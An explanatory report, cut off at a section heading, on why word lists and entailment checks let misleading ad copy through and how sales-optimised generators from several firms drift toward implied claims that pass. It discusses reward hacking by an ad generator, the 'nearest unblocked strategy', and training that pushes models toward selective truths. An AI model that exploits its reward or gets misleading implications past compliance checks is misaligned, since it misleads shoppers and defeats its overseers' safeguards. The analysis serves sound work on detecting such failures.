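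One Bolt Pharmacy advertisement announced a "pricing error" and told readers to take a quiz "before it's fixed". The ASA ruled against Bolt because another advertisement mentioned "prescription treatments" and because both led to pages showing Wegovy and Mounjaro. In a separate case, Bolt had advertised through a Facebook page called "UK Weight Loss Reviews", a name that falsely suggested independence. The ASA considered that consumers would take the page for an independent organisation, and that the claims about Bolt's low prices strengthened this impression.

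Some in the trade said the rules were hard to follow. Toby Nicol, founder of CheqUp, a rival that had complained about posts promoting Juniper, called for greater clarity. He has a point that the practical limits have changed quickly, but rule 12.12 itself is short, and SemaPen readily accepted that its advertisement had broken it.

Advertisers then tried new wording to promote tablets. On 11 June 2026 the MHRA licensed the first GLP-1 weight-loss tablet, a form of Wegovy, as a prescription-only medicine. Simple Online Pharmacy had already run an Instagram advertisement that read "NO NEEDLE. COMING SOON", according to pharmaphorum's *UK watchdog takes first action on oral weight drug adverts* (2026). In October the ASA ruled against that company and four others. Three of the five had not named the medicines, according to *ASA Targets Oral GLP-1 Advertising In Latest Weight-loss Medicines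 Rulings* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

LBC's *Four supplement pill ads banned for misleading audiences* describes four more rulings that the ASA published in November. Juniper had announced that "The weight loss pill is here", and MedExpress had promoted "New weight loss tablets" with "No needles". The other two rulings concerned Voy, which had run a bus advertisement showing a hand holding a white pill beside the words "The weight is over", and a similar advertisement on video-on-demand services. Smaller text in both mentioned glucomannan, a food supplement. These advertisements appeared within weeks of the Wegovy tablet's approval, and the ASA thought that people would probably take them to be for the new medicine despite the small print about glucomannan. Voy's chief medical officer responded that the company had developed the campaign to align with British advertising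 standards, but would not run the advertisement again.

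## Why do word lists and entailment checks pass misleading copy?

Suppose the magnesium company runs both kinds of filter. Its word list blocks "sleep", "insomnia", "hurry", "last chance", "best" and "better than". Its entailment check splits copy into statements and tests whether the product record entails each one. All three misleading lines pass both filters.

| Copy | Word list | Statements the entailment check finds | Result |
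|---|---|---|---|
| "30 servings, 30 evenings", beside a sleeping woman | No listed word | The tub holds 30 servings; at one a day, it lasts 30 evenings | Both entailed |
| "412 left" | No listed word | 412 tubs are in stock | Entailed |
| "200 mg in every serving. Why settle for less?" | No listed word | Each serving contains 200 mg | Entailed; the question is ignored |

Both filters worked correctly. The copy contains none of the listed words, and every statement the check found is true. If the record gave no daily dose, the check might flag "30 evenings", but the company could add the dose, and the photograph would still suggest sleep.

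### Word lists

A word list blocks only the wording someone thought to put on it. If the team adds "evenings", the filter now rejects "We deliver on weekday evenings" but still passes "30 servings, 30 nights". Most implicatures survive rewording, so the team would have to anticipate every way of hinting at sleep. A list is more useful against "412 left", because a copywriter who can't use "left" may well write the harmless "412 in stock".

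Even a model trained to avoid a topic can often miss it when a request doesn't use the usual word. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes image generators trained to refuse requests for pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for dangerous content. They refused 89% of ordinary requests, but only 24% of those that called feet "secondary balance units".

Word lists can't check photographs, and simple ones ignore negation. A simple list would reject "We have not tested this powder for sleep" because it contains a listed word, even though the sentence cancels the implied claim.

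### Implied claims that never become statements

An entailment check can test only the statements it extracts. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research tool that prepares chatbot answers for fact-checking. Claimify discards sentences with no verifiable content, resolves ambiguous references and breaks the rest into short claims that make sense on their own.

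Metropolitansky and Larson require every extracted claim to be true whenever the source text is true. An implicature can't meet that requirement, since the seller could cancel it without contradicting the copy. The better a tool meets the requirement, the more reliably it will leave out the implied claim that the powder improves sleep. The requirement is sensible in fact-checking, where a tool that added its own inferences would attribute to writers things they never wrote, but advertisers are responsible for what they imply.

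Splitting the text also loses what the statements convey together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, using 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model divided each summary into events, an algorithm shuffled them, and the model rewrote the summary in the shuffled order. The events were all still accurate, but the new order implied different causes. In one example, a man's violence seems to result from a woman's evening out, which actually came later.

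The researchers measured how often a checker would score a faithful summary above a misleading one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Four checkers that verified sentences or facts separately scored between 50% and 57%. GPT-4o mini scored 50% when it verified facts one by one and 64% when it judged the whole text, the best result. The figures don't carry over to advertisements, because the texts were long stories and the models are now old. But the difference between GPT-4o mini's two scores suggests that splitting a text causes some of the errors. Splitting the magnesium line "Stop lying awake. Take magnesium." would likewise remove the causal link between its two sentences.

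Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works on formal methods and fact-checking and found no accepted criterion for whether splitting a claim preserves the conditions under which it is true. Preserving what the claim implies is even harder.

### Questions and pictures

Claimify skips any sentence in which it finds nothing verifiable. Another tool in Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, Factcheck-GPT, classes questions and imperatives as non-claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a newer system that has the same first step as Claimify and stops if a sentence has no verifiable content. "Why settle for less?" would therefore probably not be checked. "Stop lying awake. Take magnesium." consists of two imperatives, so under Factcheck-GPT's categories it contains no claim to check.

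Claimify also excludes a sentence if readers would be unlikely to agree on what it means, even if part of it is clear. A fact-checking tool gives no verdict on an excluded sentence, but an advertising filter that rejects only unsupported statements would let it through unchecked.

Software can detect some of what questions take for granted. Jeretič and colleagues tested BERT, a language model from 2018, on questions such as "Did Jo's cat go?", which presupposes that Jo has a cat. BERT identified such presuppositions at least 80% of the time, among cases where it had already passed tests on both the presupposition and the effect of turning a statement into a question. But it almost never identified presuppositions about number. For example, "Both flowers that bloomed died" presupposes that exactly two flowers bloomed. "Why settle for less?" depends on a comparison of amounts, so it might be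 similarly difficult. A checker that discards questions at the start can't detect any of their presuppositions.

A vision model could describe the photograph as "a woman asleep", but that statement is about the woman, not the powder, so the product record neither supports nor contradicts it.

### The "neutral" label

The company could instead list its forbidden claims and test whether the copy conveys any of them. The software would compare "30 servings, 30 evenings" with "The powder improves sleep". Under strict logic, the first neither entails nor contradicts the second, so the filter would label the pair neutral and wouldn't flag the copy for making that claim.

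The same label has the opposite effect when the software compares the record with the copy. There, "neutral" means the record doesn't support a statement, so a strict filter rejects it. A builder who uses one strict model for both comparisons will therefore catch more fabrications but miss more implied claims.

IMPPRES, a test set by Jeretič and colleagues, was an early attempt to find out which reading such models learn. It contains over 25,000 generated sentence pairs, many with two correct labels, one logical and one pragmatic. On pairs involving "some" and "all", BERT gave the pragmatic answer 55% of the time and the logical answer 36%. It failed on most other scales of meaning; for instance, it treated "good" and "excellent" as synonyms. The researchers also had three experts examine 200 pairs from MNLI, the benchmark on which they had trained BERT to judge entailment. At least two experts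 agreed on only three implicatures and eight presuppositions, so BERT had probably learned most of its ability to handle them before that training.

Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, tried to teach models to recognise implications in more natural text. They count a sentence as entailed if it is definitely correct given the premise. An explicit entailment follows directly from the wording and grammar, while an implied entailment also depends on things such as logical reasoning, world knowledge or an understanding of conversation. If Diane invites Sophie to a party and Sophie replies "I am too tired", the text explicitly entails that Sophie claims to be tired and implies that she would rather not go.

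Havaldar and colleagues built their dataset from 10,000 examples in four existing collections, two of indirect answers to questions and two of social norms. Google's Gemini-Pro turned each example into a premise and an implied entailment, then edited the implied entailment into an explicit entailment, a neutral sentence and a contradiction. This produced 40,000 labelled sentences. The six authors checked a sample of 200, with three people labelling each, and the majority agreed with the dataset's label 93.5% of the time.

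They next trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of entailment apart and used it to estimate how many implied entailments older benchmarks contain. They also trained a model on each benchmark and tested it on the new data.

| Training benchmark | Share of its entailments that are implied | Implied entailments recognised in the new data | Explicit entailments recognised in the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
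| SNLI | 9.33% | 50.0% | 94.3% |
| MNLI | 3.68% | 52.8% | 96.5% |
| ANLI | 15.66% | 71.4% | 98.3% |
| WANLI | 5.48% | 52.5% | 90.5% |

The shares are less precise than they look. When two authors checked 80 of the classifier's labels, they agreed with 92%. If the classifier wrongly labelled 8% of each kind, the true share for MNLI would be about 11%, three times the estimate but still a small minority. The model trained on ANLI, which has the most implied entailments, also recognised the most, but ANLI's deliberate difficulty may have helped too.

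Training a model on the new data raised its accuracy on that data from 77.8% to 90.9%, and its scores on the four older benchmarks changed by at most slightly more than a percentage point. So a checker can learn to recognise implications without getting much worse at ordinary entailment.

It may not recognise them in advertisements. A model trained only on the conversations scored 96.5% on similar examples but 69.5% on the social situations. Havaldar and colleagues warn that the data may not prepare models for specialised text such as medical writing, and that some implications hold only for some readers. Their definition also requires an implied entailment to be definitely correct. Many shoppers will conclude from the magnesium advertisement that the powder improves sleep, but the copy doesn't make that definitely correct, so a careful annotator might still choose "neutral".

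Other research since IMPPRES is mixed. Havaldar and colleagues cite studies that reach opposite conclusions about whether language models understand implicature. In their own test, GPT-4o correctly labelled only 61% of implied entailments after seeing eight worked examples, though that model is now several generations old. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, cite evidence that models can learn particular implicatures, such as that "warm" coffee is not hot. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) reports that earlier work suggests models often do worse than people on such tasks.

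The instructions given to a model can also make it miss implied claims. *Let's CONFER* (2025), another test of presupposition, told models to answer "E" only if the second sentence must always be true given the first. A model that follows this instruction perfectly will never answer "E" for an implicature.

### Text and images approved separately

A reviewer who sees the magnesium photograph and "30 servings" separately has little reason to object to either, since the photograph would suit an advertisement for pillows and the text would suit a picture of the tub. At Baidu, the ranking model selects a title, description and image after the description has passed review, so reviewers may never have seen the combination shown to readers.

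This problem is common in other material too. *BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, lists harmless captions paired with provocative images among the typical violations in short video ads. *COMIC* (2026) cites research on memes and propaganda whose harm often comes from the combination of layout, text and context.

Showing a model the whole advertisement should help, but the model can still misjudge it. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, tested whether models could find rule violations in images, including an advertising set based on CAP's code. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most violations and raises few false alarms. Gemma 4 26B, a mid-sized Google model, scored 57.1 out of 100 when simply given the rules and 74.9 when used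 in their own method.

The method turns each rule into a set of simple visual conditions, joined by "and", "or" and "not", and then looks for the relevant objects, text and relations in the image. This should work for a ban on pictures of injection pens. It seems less suited to a ban on implying better sleep, because no fixed set of objects implies it. A sleeping woman, a moon, a pillow or an empty coffee cup might each do so.

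### The formal gap

Let R be the product record, S the set of statements that the check extracts from the copy, and T the set of takeaways that a significant share of readers are likely to form. The two tests are then:

- **What the check establishes:** for every statement s in S, R entails s.
- **What the company needs:** for every takeaway t in T, R supports t.

The check does not test takeaways that are in T but not in S. For "412 left", S contains only the stock figure, which the record supports. T also contains the unsupported belief that the powder is about to run out.

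A perfect logical checker would have the same gap. Chan and colleagues give examples of conclusions that follow validly from true premises and still mislead, and one of their patterns fits the magnesium powder. The powder costs £18 whenever someone buys it, so the record entails "If you order today, you pay £18", but most readers would infer that the price will go up tomorrow. Linguists call this habit of hearing "if" as "only if" conditional perfection. Chan and colleagues trace the idea to Geis and Zwicky's work on invited inferences.

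The two tests also require different relations between the evidence and the claim. A good sleep trial would support the claim that the powder improves sleep, but it wouldn't strictly entail that the powder will help the next buyer. If a company added every takeaway to S and still required strict entailment, it would block claims for which it had proper evidence.

T is also much harder to establish than S, because it depends on readers as well as on the copy and the record. In the British survey on weight-loss injections, better-informed people inferred more, so the same copy can have a different T for another audience, or for the same audience a year later.

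Chan and colleagues propose a step called claim expansion, in which a language model would list the inferences readers are likely to draw from a claim and a logical checker would then test each one. This directly addresses the gap, but they report no test of it. Their suggested score, the proportion of inferences that the checker can verify, wouldn't suit advertising as it stands. Copy with nine supported takeaways and one unsupported one, such as that the powder improves sleep, would score 90%.

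### Why a lower threshold doesn't help

Many checkers return a score instead of a yes or no, and the builder chooses the threshold at which the filter acts. A more cautious threshold may still not catch implied claims.

If the score measures how well the record supports each statement, changing the threshold makes no difference to "412 left", because the record fully supports it and it gets the highest possible score. A stricter filter would reject vaguer lines such as "A lovely start to the day" long before this one.

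If the score measures how strongly the copy suggests a forbidden claim, a lower threshold will catch more implied claims, but also a lot of honest copy. "The best magnesium in the world" suggests superiority very strongly, though most readers would treat it as puffery. "Why settle for less?" probably suggests it less strongly but is more likely to mislead, so a threshold low enough to block the question would also block the boast. A low threshold could also block ordinary description, because some shoppers have heard that magnesium helps people sleep, and even "magnesium powder, 30 servings" hints at a sleep benefit to them.

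A test on political claims gives some idea of the trade-off between catching misleading claims and clearing true ones. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 mini's ratings of how misleading claims were with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 92.3% of the false or mostly false claims but cleared only 52.2% of the true or mostly true ones.

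If a filter with those rates screened 1,000 advertisements, 50 of them misleading, it would catch 46 of the misleading ones and block 454 of the 950 honest ones, a false-block rate of 47.8%. Only about one in eleven of the advertisements it blocked would be misleading. Honest advertising copy is probably easier to clear than the disputed statements that PolitiFact examines, so the real false-block rate could be much lower. But most advertisements are honest, so even a modest rate would produce many false alarms for each misleading advertisement caught.

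Models that look for combined meanings make a similar mistake. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) describes a detector for sets of images that are harmless individually but harmful together. The detector was 91% accurate, and some of its errors came from combining innocent details into a dangerous story.

Yang and colleagues' results for real video advertisements show the same trade-off between models, although they cover every kind of violation. InternVL3-14B found 95% of the risky advertisements, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. Qwen2.5-VL-7B found only 58% of the risky advertisements, but 83% of those it flagged were risky. A larger Qwen model did better overall, finding 84% of the risky advertisements, and 77% of its flags were correct. A more capable model can therefore reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving the threshold on the same model generally reduces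 one and increases the other.

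## How does a search for more sales find this wording?

Companies keep the drafts that sell, so the claims a filter misses matter more than they would if companies published drafts at random. If misleading copy sells better than plain copy and the filter can't tell them apart, keeping what sells will raise the share of misleading copy, even if nobody intends it. A copywriter who writes "Weight Loss Pen" probably knows which word he is avoiding, but a search for sales can arrive at the same phrase by trial and error, and the marketing team may know only that it sold better than another line.

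### Drafts, live tests and training

The simplest search is to write many drafts, use a model to predict how well each will sell, and publish the one with the highest score. Suppose that one in nine of the drafts that pass the filter is misleading, and that the model correctly gives these the highest scores. A draft picked at random is misleading 11% of the time. The top-scoring draft is misleading 45% of the time in a batch of five and about 90% of the time in a batch of 20, because the company publishes a misleading draft whenever the batch contains one.

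In a live test, the company shows different lines to different shoppers and moves traffic towards the lines that do best. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week test of this kind that compared machine-written titles with human ones on a million products. As the number of machine-written titles tried per product rose, at least one of them more often got a higher click-through rate than the human title, but a smaller share of the individual titles did.

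Live tests are noisy. If one line converts 3% of readers and another converts 2%, showing each to 100 readers will produce about three sales for the first and two for the second, and chance can easily reverse that order. A conventional test needs about 3,800 readers per line to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But a company with a million products can pool its results across products, which will reveal a small advantage that many misleading lines share.

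Training changes the generator itself. The generator writes several texts for the same product, a second model scores them by predicted conversions, and the training algorithm makes texts like the high scorers more likely. Misleading drafts become more common in later batches, whereas they stay as rare as before if the company only picks among finished drafts. A generator that has learned to write "evenings" for magnesium may also hint at sleep when it advertises herbal tea. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback shifted a model towards selective truths in a simulated marketplace.

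### The formula

A generator trained only to maximise its reward would end up repeating its highest-scoring text. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, as Wang and colleagues do at Baidu to keep the writing fluent. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each text the new model writes, it takes the logarithm of how many times likelier that text has become, and it averages the results. Training then tries to maximise:

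average reward − β × KL divergence

With a filter added, the best possible solution is:

**q(y) = a(y) × F(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z**

- **y** is a text.
- **a(y)** is the probability that the original model writes it.
- **q(y)** is its new probability, after selection.
- **F(y)** is 1 if the text passes the filter and 0 if the filter blocks it.
- **r(y)** is the reward, here the conversion rate in percentage points.
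- **β** sets the strength of the penalty, in the same units as the reward.
- **Z** is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

If a text's reward is higher by β, its probability relative to the other texts is multiplied by e (about 2.7). A smaller β therefore means stronger selection for high-reward texts.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof of the version without a filter. Any other set of probabilities scores lower than q by exactly β times its KL divergence from q. That divergence is positive unless the two sets are identical, so q has the highest score. The same proof works with a filter if it starts from the original model restricted to texts that pass.

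The filter only multiplies the result by 0 or 1, and a misleading text that passes gets a 1, just as an honest one does. In the rest of the formula, only the reward depends on what readers believe, and it goes up if a false belief makes them buy.

The formula describes training most directly, although real training may stop before it reaches the optimum. It also applies to live tests with the same penalty. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies a learner that must discover the rewards by trying the options, and the optimum has the same form. Picking the best of several drafts is a closely related method. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), it does essentially as well as any method can at beating the original model's texts for a given KL divergence. It doesn't follow the formula exactly,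 especially with few drafts, but *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that a version with some randomness in the choice gets closer to the formula as the number of drafts grows.

### A thousand drafts

Suppose the generator writes 1,000 drafts for the magnesium powder. The filter blocks the 100 that state falsehoods, such as "400 mg per serving". Another 100 mislead by implication and convert at 3%. The other 800 are not misleading and convert at 2%. The filter passes these 900 drafts, of which about 11% are misleading.

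At β = 0.5, the extra percentage point multiplies the probability of each misleading draft, relative to a plain one, by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. The 100 misleading drafts count for as much as 739 plain ones, so their share is 739 ÷ (739 + 800), or 48%. At β = 0.25, the factor is exp(4), or about 55, and the share is 87%.

Meanwhile, the average conversion rate rises from 2.1% to 2.5% and then 2.9%, and every published line has passed the filter.

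The filter also changes which wording the search favours. Suppose false drafts convert at 4%. With no filter and β = 0.25, 98% of the copy would be false and 2% would mislead by implication. Turning on the filter removes every falsehood, but the share that misleads by implication rises to 87%. Readers are probably still better off, since a hint about sleep is usually less harmful than a wrong dose.

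AI safety researchers call this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". An article of that name, about AI systems in general, argues that a search blocked from one solution will often find a similar one that scores well for the same reason. It compares this to businesses that respond to a new law by adopting a practice that barely complies with its letter. The problem arises when there are too many possible solutions for anyone to list, as there are with hints about sleep. It doesn't arise in noughts and crosses, where a player banned from the centre square has no other square that works like it, and anyone can check all nine.

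### Does misleading copy sell better?

The share of misleading copy after selection depends on the difference between the two conversion rates. The table shows this share for several possible differences, starting from 11% each time.

| Advantage of misleading copy, in percentage points | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 48% | 87% |
| +0.5 | 25% | 48% |
| +0.1 | 13% | 16% |
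| 0 | 11% | 11% |
| −0.3 | 6% | 4% |

If implying a claim doesn't help sell the product, selecting for sales won't change the share of copy that implies one. This could easily happen with a product that people buy on price alone.

There is good evidence that misleading claims can increase sales. *Demand for “Healthy” Products* (Rao and Wang, 2015) studied four products whose makers had agreed with the FTC to stop making certain health claims. Kellogg's, for example, had advertised that its Frosted Mini-Wheats cereal was "clinically shown to improve kids' attentiveness by nearly 20%". After the claims ended, each product's monthly revenue fell by between 12% and 67%. Revenue did not fall significantly for comparison products that shoppers were unlikely to switch to. The losses came mainly from newer customers rather than loyal ones.

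These figures probably overstate how much the claims increased sales. The FTC's orders received national press coverage, so some shoppers may have stopped buying because they learned the company had misled them. The revenue losses are also measured from each product's earlier peak.

In *Do “Made in USA” Claims Matter?*, Kong and Rao avoided the publicity problem by running an experiment on eBay. They auctioned about 900 American-made screen protectors and varied only whether the listing said "Made in USA". Chicago Booth's *The ‘Made-in-USA’ Label Boosts Prices, but Just a Little* reports that the average price was 26 cents and that protectors with the label sold for 7 cents more. This is strong evidence that a few words can raise what people pay, but the claim was express and true. Most of the claims in Rao and Wang's study were also express. The best evidence on implied claims is still Burke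 and colleagues' experiment with invented ibuprofen brands, which measured intentions to buy. Implied claims plausibly raise sales, but a full percentage point is only an assumption.

The example also assumes that all plain drafts sell equally well. Suppose one of the 800 is an honest line that converts at 4%. At β = 0.25, it takes 32% of the total, and the misleading share falls from 87% to 59%. At β = 0.1, the honest line takes more than 99%. Very strong selection favours misleading copy only if the best-selling drafts are misleading, so the search is less risky for a company with good honest copy.

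### Refunds and lost trust

A different reward can reverse the effect. Suppose the company counts only sales that customers don't return. If 10% of buyers who saw plain copy return the powder, the rate for plain copy falls from 2% to 1.8%. If half of those who saw misleading copy return it, the rate for misleading copy falls from 3% to 1.5%. Misleading copy is now 0.3 percentage points worse, so the last row of the table applies and the same search would make it rarer, even though nobody had labelled any of it as misleading.

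With the same 10% return rate for plain copy, more than 40% of misled buyers would have to return the powder before selection turned against misleading copy. Many may never learn that they were misled. Rao and Wang chose health claims partly because buyers find them hard to verify even after repeated purchases. Someone who takes magnesium and still sleeps badly may blame coffee, and someone who sleeps well may wrongly credit the powder. Buyers could more easily discover that a rival's powder also contains 200 mg, or that the shop still has plenty of tubs a month after "412 left". Refunds would therefore probably discourage the sleep claim least.

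Lost trust is harder to measure. A customer who feels cheated may avoid the whole brand for years, but a two-week test of advertising lines will record only her purchase and credit it to the line that misled her.

### Random errors and blind spots

The example assumes the filter always passes implied claims. A filter that made mistakes at random would be easier to fix. Suppose it blocked nine in ten misleading drafts, whatever their wording. Ten would get through and make up 1.2% of the copy that passes. Selection at β = 0.25 would still raise their share to 41%, because it favours any draft that passes and sells. But if the company ran the filter again, and the second run's errors were independent of the first's, only one misleading draft would be left on average, and its share after selection would be about 6%. By contrast, "412 left" would pass the second run for the same reason it passed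 the first.

The difference matters even more in training. Suppose a blocked draft scores 0 points, plain copy scores 2, and misleading copy that gets through scores 3. A misleading wording that the random filter stops nine times in ten averages 0.3 points, so training would steer the generator away from it. A misleading wording that a filter always misses scores 3 every time, so training steers the generator towards it.

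Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that, for a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems, at least six of eight language models acting as judges marked the answer as correct. A majority vote among those judges would have passed all of these answers. Similarly, eight entailment checks would all pass "412 left".

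Writing more drafts doesn't help either. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that generating answers until one passes an imperfect check cannot reduce the check's chance of passing a wrong answer, which limits accuracy however much computing power the developer uses. The paper's tests used computer code, but the same limit applies to the magnesium drafts. If the company published passing drafts at random, 89% would be honest, whether the generator wrote a thousand drafts or a million. Selecting them by sales at β = 0.25 lowers that share to 13%.

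## How do working ad-writing systems combine sales rewards with compliance checks?

Meta, Alibaba and Baidu train their generators on clicks or predicted conversions. Amazon steers a ready-made language model with prompts, and Tencent rewrites video advertisements that its moderation system has rejected. *R³* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Tencent system, the newest of the five. The five teams measured clicks, conversions, approvals or take-up by advertisers, but none measured what readers came to believe.

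| System | What raises the score | What limits claims | Main reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AdLlama | Predicted clicks | The advertiser's choice of text | Click-through rate up 6.7% |
| Alibaba's CTOP | Clicks in live tests | An instruction not to invent details | Click-through rate up 1.11% at full traffic |
| Amazon's MarketingFM | No trained reward | A word list and a reviewing model | Clicks up 8% to 9% |
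| Baidu's RELATE | Predicted conversions, quality and variety | A word list and a risk-control reward | Conversions per view up 9.19% |
| Tencent's R³ | Passing moderation, then keeping the message | The platform's violation detector | 85.5% of rewrites compliant |

### Training on clicks alone

To train AdLlama, Jiang and colleagues first built a model that predicts which of two texts will get more clicks. They used about 7 million pairs of human-written advertisements that differed only in their main text, so the image and the target audience couldn't explain the difference. On new pairs the model picked the winner about 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They then trained the generator to maximise:

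**predicted appeal − β × KL divergence − α × length**

The last term discourages long-winded text. The formula doesn't account for whether a claim is true or allowed. The model was trained on advertisements that had already run, and had presumably passed whatever checks Meta applied at the time, so in effect it learned which permitted texts people click on.

Meta trained AdLlama using a predictor that was only slightly better than guessing, but the predictor was still useful. In a ten-week test in early 2024, Meta gave AdLlama to about half of 34,849 American advertisers and gave the rest an older generator that imitated good examples. The click-through rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the older generator.

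The main safeguard Jiang and colleagues describe is the advertiser, who can edit or ignore the suggestions and may run up to five versions of the text. Advertisers know their products, so they can readily spot an invented discount. But they also want clicks and may not notice what a line implies. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, which suggests they liked its copy.

The Meta team saw its generator exploit the reward. After a certain point in training, the predicted appeal kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive, so the team chose an earlier version using a second click model and a small set of human preferences. This is a sensible way to avoid garbled copy, but it is less likely to catch a fluent line that misleads, because the second model was also trained on clicks and the people were judging which text they preferred.

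Chen and colleagues at Alibaba trained a product-title generator directly on the results of live tests. They generated five titles for each of 200,000 products and showed them to shoppers alongside the human-written titles. Whenever a generated title got a higher click-through rate than the human-written one, they paired the two and trained the generator to prefer the generated title.

Many of these wins were probably luck, so the team ran the same test in parallel on a second group of shoppers. A pair counted in full only if the same title won in both groups, and half otherwise. Pairs with a larger difference in clicks also counted more. Both adjustments improved the results. They would also help the generator learn any misleading wording that reliably wins by a wide margin, because the weights depend only on clicks.

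In a two-week trial on a million new products, the trained generator's titles got 4.76% more clicks per view than the human ones. When Alibaba used the system across all its traffic, the gain was 1.11%.

The only claim check that Chen and colleagues at Alibaba describe is a prompt instruction not to fabricate details, such as prices, promotions or endorsements, that are missing from the product information. The instruction does not cover implied claims. One of the example titles that the generator learns to imitate begins "Say Goodbye to Back Pain" and then tells the reader to start with a particular support belt. The accompanying notes say to reuse the structure by opening with the customer's problem and following it with a call to action. "Stop lying awake. Take magnesium." has the same structure. The belt's seller may have had good evidence for the claim its title implies, but that evidence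 does not support a similar claim about another product.

The paper's examples of finished titles are more reassuring. For a child's drinking cup, a title with the phrase "Safer, More Comfortable Drinking" did badly, and the trained generator instead listed the cup's capacity and dustproof lid. For a heated knee massager, the human-written title used the word "therapeutic" and the generated one did not. The team chose these examples to illustrate style, so they can't show how often training removed or added a doubtful claim.

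### A word list and a reviewing model

Amazon's MarketingFM generates ad copy by prompting Claude Haiku, an AI model from Anthropic, and checks the copy with a word list and a reviewing model. The system has no trained sales reward.

Liu and colleagues compared the automated verdicts with those of human reviewers on 150,000 texts and found that they agreed on 89.6%. A checker that approved everything would have agreed with the reviewers more often, because they accepted about 97% of the texts. The automated check passed more than half of the texts that the reviewers rejected and rejected about 9% of those they accepted. Under the strictest thresholds the team tried, it still passed about a third of the texts that the reviewers rejected, and it blocked more than a third of those they accepted.

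The human verdicts weren't very reliable either. When the team rechecked a sample, it found mistakes in 29% of the rejections and 3% of the acceptances. Since reviewers accepted nearly all the texts, this implies that they wrongly accepted about 2.9% of the total, slightly more than the share they rejected.

Of the five projects, Amazon's came closest to checking for implied claims. Under its guidelines, annotators had to reject copy that exaggerated a benefit beyond what was reasonable or substantiated, but nobody asked shoppers what they took from the copy. The reviewing model scored copy for relevance and generality. Neither score directly measures exaggeration, although Liu and colleagues write that comparing copy with product data helps to prevent it.

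Better product data may have reduced overclaiming more than the checks did. The first version of the system looked up products by similarity of meaning and confused the Stanley Cup hockey trophy with a popular brand of drinking cup. Reviewers rejected 15% of its copy and marked 7% as overclaiming. The team then switched to the products that appear on the shop's search pages, and overclaiming fell to about 0.4% of the copy. The prompts and the set of search terms also changed between the two tests, so the new data may not explain the whole improvement.

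The sales results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports click-through rates up to 9% higher, but the detailed results give 9% as the increase in the number of clicks on desktop computers. The search engine had shown the advertisements more often, and the change in click-through rate was not statistically significant.

### Adding a risk-control reward

RELATE is the only one of the five systems that trains on predicted conversions and compliance together. Wang and colleagues combine rewards for predicted conversions, variety and quality. The quality reward covers length, format, relevance, correctness and risk control. The risk-control part discourages exaggerated or misleading claims based on past violations and an assessment of the copy's meaning, so as described it goes further than a word list.

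The word list, however, affects training more precisely. The rewards for predicted conversions, relevance and correctness apply to the text as a whole, while each blacklisted word carries its own penalty at the exact point where it appears. The generator therefore gets clear guidance on which word to avoid, but only a general score for whatever it writes instead.

Wang and colleagues added the rewards one at a time and compared the results after 150 training steps.

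| Rewards in use | Predicted conversion rate | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| Plus conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| Plus variety | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| Plus semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| Plus penalties on individual words (RELATE) | 0.203% | 0.939 |

The semantic quality score combines correctness, relevance and risk control. It fell by a quarter when the team rewarded predicted conversions. It recovered when they rewarded it directly, but the predicted conversion rate then fell by more than 40%. Perhaps some of the extra conversions had depended on incorrect or risky copy. The paper gives only the combined score, though, so the drop in quality could also come from irrelevant text that misled nobody. Wang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to competition between the rewards during training, which slows progress on each.

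In live use, the full system raised the rate at which people who saw an advertisement clicked and converted by 9.19% over Baidu's older generator. Its compliance rate was 93.98%, compared with 73% for the older generator and 82.7% for a version that had only imitated successful advertisements. Baidu measured compliance with its own automated risk system, so an advertisement whose implied claim got past that system would have counted as compliant.

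Human annotators also compared 300 pairs of texts for correctness and natural expression, without knowing which model had written each text. They preferred RELATE's text to the imitation-trained version's in 49% of cases and thought it worse in 9%. They were not asked what the advertisements had led them to believe.

RELATE's published examples are hard to classify. For people searching for ways to correct short sight, the baseline copy recommended an unnamed method that takes 15 minutes a day at home. RELATE dropped the method but told parents to "Seize the Critical Window for Vision Correction", which could make them feel that time is running out. Its weight-loss copy promised "Science-Backed" results and gave fairly cautious advice to lose half a kilogram to a kilogram a week. Some readers might find RELATE's copy more honest than the baseline, and others might find it more urgent. Only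 a copy test could show which effect is larger.

### Tencent's rewriting system

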